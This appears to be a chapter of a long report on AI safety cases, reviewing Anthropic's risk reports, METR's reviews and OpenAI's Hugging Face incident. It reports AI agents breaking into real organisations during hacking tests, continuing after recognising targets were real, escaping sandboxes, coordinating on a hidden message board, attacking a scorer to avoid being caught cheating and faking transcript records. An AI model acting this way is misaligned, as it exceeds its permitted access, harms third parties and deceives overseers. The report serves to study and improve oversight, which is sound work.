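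### From five months to none

Opus 4 had been in use since May 2025, five months before the report came out. Bowman said the work took about six months. His team spent most of its time asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people.

Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The report's own conditions excluded them, partly because they were better at recognising tests. Anthropic could therefore tell the public about the risk from its early-summer models but not from its newest ones.

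Anthropic's reporting sped up in 2026. In February it published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again judging the risk very low but not negligible. That month it also published its first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), with sabotage as one section. On 7 April it published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the update, explaining among other things that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

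By June Anthropic was including a short assessment of alignment risk in the system card, which readers got when the model came out. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed section. It gave no number for either term, so readers could not have worked out which was right. Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

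Anthropic still publishes full reports every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That edition covers eight pathways instead of nine, omitting leaks, which Anthropic had considered the hardest to control.

### What the reviewers disputed

Two groups checked the 2025 report before publication. One was a team at Anthropic whose job is to find faults in the company's safety work. It had access to the same information and wrote its own critique. According to Bowman, the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

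The other reviewer, METR, also agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low. Its staff saw the unredacted report and unpublished evidence, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They wanted to check the company's answers against what employees believed, but managed to interview only one employee. Anthropic could review METR's text for confidential material before publication and made no changes.

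METR's questions led to an important correction. Anthropic can look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but this works less well if training has discouraged the model from writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4 had faced negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Over successive drafts, the number of significant objections from METR fell from six to three.

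METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing anything down. It might also recognise tests this way and behave well only during them. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, but this reason becomes weaker as models improve.

METR became more critical in 2026. Its review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026) accepted the overall conclusion but found several supporting claims weak. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rejected the argument in a different part of the February report, on models automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion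 that this risk was very low. It published this criticism in May, along with a second review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report.

### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

On 24 July 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which it repeated that it had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk. The same day, its staff identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

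The staff had begun looking a day earlier because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the staff searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real organisations. In each run the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

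- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It stole a security company's credentials this way and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
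- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the company was real and stopped.

The search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The UK's AISI has reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5.

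Anthropic's records were good enough for investigators to find three of the incidents within a day of starting and to follow each model's reasoning. But the investigators started about three months after the earliest of those three incidents, and only because another company had an accident.

### Did the incidents contradict the reports?

The incidents did not directly refute any of the conclusions about the nine pathways. Those pathways were about AI laboratories and governments, not hacking exercises that reached strangers, so the harm fell outside the argument, as it did with the swollen battery at the online shop. Anthropic also found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

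The behaviour of Opus 4.7 is harder to dismiss. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definition of misalignment that Anthropic adopted in August. The definition covers reasoning that could affect a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Continuing to attack a company after recognising that the company is real seems to fit this definition, even if the model thought the attack was part of its task.

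The incidents did the most damage to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice trouble. In 2025 it had argued that affected users would report a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents to it. When it contacted the organisations in July, neither of the two it could reach had detected the break-in. METR's remark about weeks of use without major incidents was also weaker evidence than it looked, because an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system and nobody knew. The remark may still have been accurate, since it was about public use. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that claims to have found none would be more convincing.

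In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It repeated the new rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. According to thezvi's summary, the report's separate claims still implied that the risk was very low, and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was a sensible response to a surprise, but it does not resolve thezvi's doubt that Anthropic would notice the next problem.

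Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on biological weapons because its filters for dangerous biology had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges between models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Even thezvi, who disputes many of the report's arguments, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

Outside reviews of the August report took longer than the short assessments in system cards. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared about ten weeks after the report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

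METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. The extra access made METR's judgement better informed, but the public still had to take much of it on trust.

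### Could a laboratory do better?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether companies could write a strong safety case for much more capable models, and whether they should spend time trying. Sceptics think a company would have to protect its models from the best government hackers and show that the models were not scheming, and neither looks likely within a few years.

The second task is demanding. Suppose a company wants the chance of a catastrophe from scheming to be at most 0.25%, and its best evidence still leaves a 3% chance that the model is a schemer. The company must then show that its safeguards would stop a schemer at least 11 times out of 12. It is difficult to test whether safeguards would work against a model trying to defeat them when the models available for testing aren't trying to do so.

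The sceptics also doubt that a company would stop work because it could not make a safety argument, since less careful rivals would carry on. If development will continue anyway, they would prefer an honest estimate of the danger to an attempt to prove safety. Some share Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Anthropic's choice of a risk report fits their preference for estimating the danger, though its reports still contain a long argument that the risk is low.

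Supporters reply that writing the argument makes researchers think more clearly, even if the result is imperfect. Bowman's experience is good evidence for this, and engineers can act on what his team found whether or not anyone believes the final conclusion. While tracing the nine pathways, the team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the pathways. The exercise also produced ten possible improvements. Anthropic thought one of them, automated monitoring of most internal use with the power to stop a model, might cut the risk more than tenfold.

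The exercise's findings depend on which dangers its authors consider. None of the ten improvements on Anthropic's list was about keeping hacking tests off the internet. The first of the four break-ins happened about three months after Anthropic published the list.

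## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: warnings that did not reach the people in charge

The accident that led Anthropic to search its own test records happened at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

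OpenAI gives these dates in the technical report it published on 26 August. The report also shows that in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. They saw more signs in June and early July. Staff investigated the alerts, but the leaders handling the response in July did not know what their colleagues had found.

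### What the written safeguards covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main plan for preventing severe harm from its models. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that threshold.

Under the framework, a model with "High" hacking ability needs safeguards against misuse before the public can use it, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Apart from security controls, OpenAI requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the "Critical" level. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release, so it could have had High hacking ability without needing either set of safeguards.

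Thresholds alone cannot easily close this gap. OpenAI was running the test to find out how good its models were at hacking, and a safeguard that applies only after a model is shown to be dangerous does not yet apply during the test that would show it. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level.

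OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms, warning in the framework that models able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could compromise its ability to track every other risk. (A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which a model can act without affecting anything outside.) OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. On 28 May, two days after agents had got onto the internet through a gap in the sandbox, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

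None of these documents is a safety case for the research environment in which the agents ran. The closest thing in the Preparedness Framework is a "safeguards report", and there is no public sign of one for that environment. OpenAI may have an unpublished argument. Judging from the public record, though, the incident is a test of documented governance, meaning the policies, thresholds and approvals a company says it uses to manage risk. It offers only limited evidence of what a safety case would have added.

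### From the first note to the break-in

The agents used a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines. Many separate tests shared it, and the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and the server became a message board. | OpenAI reports no reaction at the time. |
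| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet without permission. | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the server. | An alert went off on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
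| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server. | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about. |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. | Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI knew. |
| 19–21 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. |

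The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI says that eight days later neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach those leaders, or what the team that saw the board in May did about it.

The leaders in July were therefore dealing with what looked like a break-in to one server. They removed the login details the agents had shared, blocked the weak points and told the server software's developer about the flaw. These steps were sensible, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, because the repair had closed particular routes but had not made the agents less inclined to look for new ones.

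A follow-up in May might even have pointed to Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in another research project found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it shows agents using strangers' credentials on the same platform weeks earlier.

The alert that finally worked was set off by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Even without it, OpenAI would probably have learnt the truth eventually, since its server's name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents were still extending their access four and a half hours later. In between, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

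In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says "should have".

### Safeguards that were running somewhere else

OpenAI had several safeguards that might have prevented the attack or caught it early, but it used them in its products and other parts of its research. Some blocked requests for help with dangerous hacking. Others were standing instructions for a model to stay within its task. A system called auto-review had a second model check risky actions before they went ahead. Other safeguards monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

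After the incident, OpenAI tried some of these measures on the same kind of test. With the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so if the reduction had applied to them directly, about seven would still have taken part. Just one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. Because every agent could see what the others posted on the message board, the rate at which a single agent misbehaves is a poor guide to what a large group will do.

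OpenAI had a good reason for leaving out some of the safeguards. As OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed the incident, it was trying to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled the measurement. That reason does not apply to the monitors, because reading an agent's reasoning and alerting a person doesn't lower the agent's score.

The monitors were absent because OpenAI had decided that other work was riskier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company focused on models in use internally and on the training of its most advanced models, where strong abilities were combined with access to tools and networks. A hacking test on a machine that supposedly had no internet access must have looked safer. The computing power needed for monitoring may also have mattered, since OpenAI estimates that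 its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learnt from this incident, so success on the same incident is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next one. The security team also received an alert on 27 June, but the test continued.

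### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

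They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The agents divided the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, while a few refused.

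The investigators could also explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had said that the models were after the answers to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, but the messages and reasoning showed that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Many had impossible tasks, though, and expected an automated scorer to check for cheating and fail them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could avoid being caught. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

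None of this would have become known without saved records. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and they revised their findings.

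The records had weaknesses that matter for any later investigation:

- Agents had faked part of the record in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. They could not rule out subtler ones.
- The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.
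- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the underlying systems to change it. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had.
- There was far too much text for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about the faked commands. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts, and neither report makes clear whether they are.

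The biggest limitation was the scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting and the 19 July alert. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The 27 June alert fell within the period, but the two sides had agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The public therefore has independent evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but must rely on OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop them.

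OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

### What a safety case could have changed

Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI made the connection nine days later. Hugging Face, which could not read the agents' reasoning, had cut them off by 13 July. Noticing a failure sooner is one of the four benefits that people claim for safety cases, and a safety case might well have helped here. It would have needed a claim such as "if an agent gets out of the sandbox, staff will know within an hour", supported by evidence that a monitor was running on these tests. None of OpenAI's reasoning monitors was running on them.

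That depends on whoever writes the safety case checking where the monitors ran. A careless safety case could have relied on monitors that were absent from these tests, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on a missing fire suppression system.

OpenAI and Hugging Face already kept good records. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. A safety case that relied on logs to reveal misbehaviour could have improved OpenAI's records in one respect, by leading a reviewer to ask whether the agents could change those logs.

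A safety case might have helped most before the attack, by exposing the assumptions that had failed. OpenAI's tests assumed that agents without permission could not reach the internet and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Both assumptions were false by the end of May. If a safety case had stated them as claims, the team's observation that month would have refuted them, and every test that depended on them would have needed a new justification. Before restarting the tests in July, someone would have had to argue that both claims were true again, not just show that the server no longer had the known flaws.

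But people have to keep a safety case up to date. The team in May would still have had to report the problem to whoever maintained it, and that person would have needed the authority to suspend the tests. OpenAI's staff already had one way to report problems, and the information still did not reach the people in charge.

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised letting the test continue after responders had identified the test, the message board and how agents were using the server to move through the network. A lack of analysis therefore explains little of the decision. OpenAI has not given the staff's reasons. Because the test measured hacking ability, they may have taken an alert about agents probing a network as a sign that it was working.

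With a safety case, the responders could have known in advance that this alert meant a claim had failed. A short written rule could have done the same, and OpenAI has now adopted something close to one. When its new monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders to the June alert diagnosed the problem correctly, but the old arrangements allowed them to carry on. Under a rule like the new one, their diagnosis would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

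OpenAI's staff could stop a model when its behaviour worried them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how they paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered the link between its agents and Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face about the link that day and the public the next, which was far more candid than Cruise had been with its regulators.

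### How unusual was it?

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. The second point is fair, because testing can show that a sandbox resists known attacks but can't rule out undiscovered flaws in the software inside it.

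The first point is less convincing. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, so agents were bound to meet tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased sharply during one of its training runs, but OpenAI discovered this only when it looked back after the incident. The rate of such communication would have been a good safety performance indicator, with a limit above which training had to stop.

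The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers, not only OpenAI, defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Wijk and colleagues had access to neither the research model nor its training data.

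Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs an AI governance network, is quoted in Governance Intelligence criticising companies that try to control AI with "documentation, static settings and occasional reviews". He has a professional interest in the subject, but he is right that OpenAI's documents had not kept up with what its agents could do. His criticism applies better to the missing monitors than to the decision of 27 June, when staff were looking at a live alert and had understood it.

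Others complained about what OpenAI had disclosed. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a good deal a month later, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it still left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. For anyone trying to learn from the response, the more serious omission is what happened to the warnings inside the company. State investigators may find out, since Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

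OpenAI did make changes, some of which delayed its training. It paused some training for two weeks and, as it later reported, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and has since written guidelines for safety cases. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now also requires reasoning monitors during any training or testing with tools.

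That rule would have covered both models in the July attack, but it still depends on how capable each model is by itself. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board had together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. A large group of weaker models might do the same, and OpenAI's rule would not require anyone to monitor them.

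## Designs for a safety case that is kept up to date

A living safety case is one that people revise whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had none for the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When its staff saw agents on the internet in May, nothing required anyone to ask whether the tests should continue. Engineers who work on driverless cars have a procedure for reconsidering such decisions, and AI researchers have been adapting it since 2024.

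### The update cycle at the online shop

The online shop's safety case says that cheats will get no more than $1,000 a month out of its refund chatbot. To keep that claim current, the shop would work through these steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the claim. Three matter most here. The model is the version that the testers attacked, cheats succeed about as rarely as the testers did (0.3% of the time), and no more than 2% of refund requests come from cheats.
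2. Attach a safety performance indicator to each assumption. The shop can check the model's version number every hour. Accounts staff can count wrongful refunds by comparing payments with what customers sent back, and they can estimate the share of cheats from a sample of requests.
3. Set a threshold for each indicator.
4. Compare the indicators with their thresholds, and tell a named person when one crosses the line.
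5. Restrict or stop the system. The shop might hand all refunds back to its staff.
6. Revise the argument. This means finding out what changed, repeating every test that the change affects and rewriting any claim that no longer holds.
7. Have someone with authority approve the new version before the chatbot gets its powers back.

The right alarm threshold depends on how much room for error the argument leaves. The shop expects 1.2 wrongful refunds a month, and ten would use up the $1,000. An alarm at two would go off in about a third of normal months, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm at ten would go off only once the money was gone. An alarm at four would give a false alarm about once in 30 months, and the shop would have lost at most $400 when it went off.

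The share of requests that come from cheats needs less attention. If cheats keep failing as often as the testers did, they would have to send a sixth of all requests before the shop lost $1,000, so a threshold of 5% would be cautious enough. Any change to the version number counts as a breach.

When the supplier replaced the shop's model on a Thursday, the alarm didn't go off until Saturday, after about 400 bad refunds worth nearly $40,000. The version check would have caught the change that Thursday. Staff would have handled refunds for a few days while the testers attacked the new model and found that it paid bad refunds. The testers would not have had to repeat the tests of the $100 limit and the log-in check, since neither depends on the model. The shop still needs to count wrongful refunds, because a cheat can find a new wording that works even if the model hasn't changed.

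Some events should reopen a safety case even if no indicator has moved, such as a new use, a new tool or an accident at another company. Some laws now set their own triggers. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This new estimate, rather than an accident, led OpenAI to extend its requirement for new monitoring from training and tests with tools to everything Astra did with tools.

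The first step, listing the assumptions, is the hardest because people seldom think to write down what has always been true. OpenAI explained in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. A new model, built for long tasks, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI has since built new tests from these failures. "A blocked model gives up" would have been a useful assumption to list, but nobody had much reason to list it while every model behaved that way.

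### From driverless cars to language models

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020. Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, was its main author.

These indicators differ from ordinary performance figures because each is tied to a claim in the safety case. A robotaxi company might track hard braking for years without knowing what to do if it becomes more frequent. But if its safety case claims that the cars seldom brake hard because they see obstacles early, an increase means the claim may be false, and someone has to investigate. The company can then learn that its argument is wrong before anyone gets hurt. The standard largely lets companies choose their own claims and thresholds, so they can still choose poor ones.

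In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed using the same indicators for frontier models and storing the argument in a form that software can check. When a test result changes, the software would flag the claims that depend on it, and people would decide what to do. Cârlan and colleagues worked through an example about a model's hacking ability and stressed that the first version of the argument still has to be right. Updating the Nimrod's safety case would not have helped if everyone who revised it had kept believing that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting.

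Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They explain why the older practice of certifying a fixed design suits AI badly. An engineer who certifies a train's brakes knows what the brakes should do and can expect them to work much the same way next year. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no right answers to test the model against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody had formally certified. A company that builds on another firm's model cannot freeze the design, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

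Lee and colleagues would divide the upkeep among three tools, which so far are only a proposal. A "builder" would feed each new test and monitoring result into the developer's safety case. A "validator" would help government assessors or accredited outsiders check that the evidence is genuine and that the safeguards still work. A "registry" would keep the approved versions, so that overseers could compare them and trace what changed. The registry would have helped readers work out which of Anthropic's models a given risk report covered.

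### What AI researchers left out

In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep working on it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, rather than focus on the moment of release as Clymer and colleagues did in their 2024 framework for a "deployment window". A developer who starts at release cannot show that it made safer choices during development, because it kept no record of them and may not have made any.

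Some choices that affect a safety case come long before release. A developer can change a model's training to limit what it knows about chemical or biological weapons. It can also ask, before building a new kind of model, whether improving performance will make the model's reasoning unreadable to people. If it doesn't ask, it may want to argue a year later that monitors will detect bad intentions in the model's reasoning, and find that the monitors can read little of it.

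Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining (the first and longest part of a language model's training), because choices at one stage affect the risks at the next. They reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that developers turn good safety arguments into fixed standards, because the standards would not change with the system.

A standard cannot replace the argument in a safety case, but a safety case that is kept up to date needs some fixed rules. Someone who gets an alert at three in the morning has no time to weigh an argument, so a rule such as "pause unless you can show that this is a false alarm" is much more useful.

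Feakins and colleagues' criticism is a little too broad. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discussed updating briefly, and Cârlan and colleagues had also already written about it. The older industries have not always followed their own advice. In 2008 the safety engineer Tim Kelly complained about "shelf-ware", safety cases that people finish and then leave on the shelf. Older practice is a good guide to what a developer should do, but weaker evidence that the developer's staff will do it.

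### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines that apply long before release. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but a lesser document would do for now. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

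A reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The document has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Other rules govern what people do with the document and what happens during and after training:

- A colleague writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
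- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- OpenAI keeps records of what agents do in training, tests and internal use, in a form that nobody can alter.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff start a plan for pausing every run that it affects.
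- After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI looks for the root cause with experiments and publishes its conclusions. It also tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

Several of these rules would have helped earlier in the year. Unalterable records would have removed doubts about the transcripts that agents had partly faked, and a pause plan could have been used to suspend the hacking tests in May.

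The written dissent is a good response to Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, because someone who did not write the argument looks for its flaws and the authors cannot ignore the findings. But the dissenter still works for the company and must be willing to annoy colleagues.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that their dismissal the week before had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, which was about outside contacts and access to an executive's email, not a written dissent. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, OpenAI will find it harder to get honest dissents.

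A simpler limit on the veto is that leaders can veto only what they know about. In July the leaders handling the first signs of the attack did not know what their staff had seen. According to 卜, OpenAI also makes the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts safety in performance reviews. This gives the leader a reason to find out what staff have noticed, but it may also make the leader reluctant to have it called an incident.

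### Fifteen minutes to notice, two and a half hours to stop

In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect. It described its later controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised these controls and an incident from 20 September, eight days before the guidelines came out.

An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that converts website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and it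 blocked the route at two independent layers.

Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on the spring, when agents had unauthorised internet access for weeks before anyone acted effectively, but the delay in stopping the agents is less reassuring. An automatic pause for unanswered alerts would have made no difference, because someone answered this alert within minutes. Someone had also answered the alert of 27 June, and both times the agents carried on while people looked at the problem. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August fits the problem better. If this alert was of the most serious kind, the responders took about two hours too long to stop the agents under that rule.

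OpenAI has since automated one of these decisions. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the work now stops and the security team gets a call.

The Control Room, which appears on OpenAI's *Safety* news page under 9 November, is for other emergencies. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if researchers forgot to build an off switch into their program. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too, which is the safe outcome.

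A fast switch helps only after someone has decided to use it. If the decision took most of the two and a half hours in September, the Control Room would have saved little of that time. Outsiders can compare a stopping time with OpenAI's promise, but they can't tell whether a written dissent has ever changed a training plan unless OpenAI publishes it.

### What a 1% sample misses

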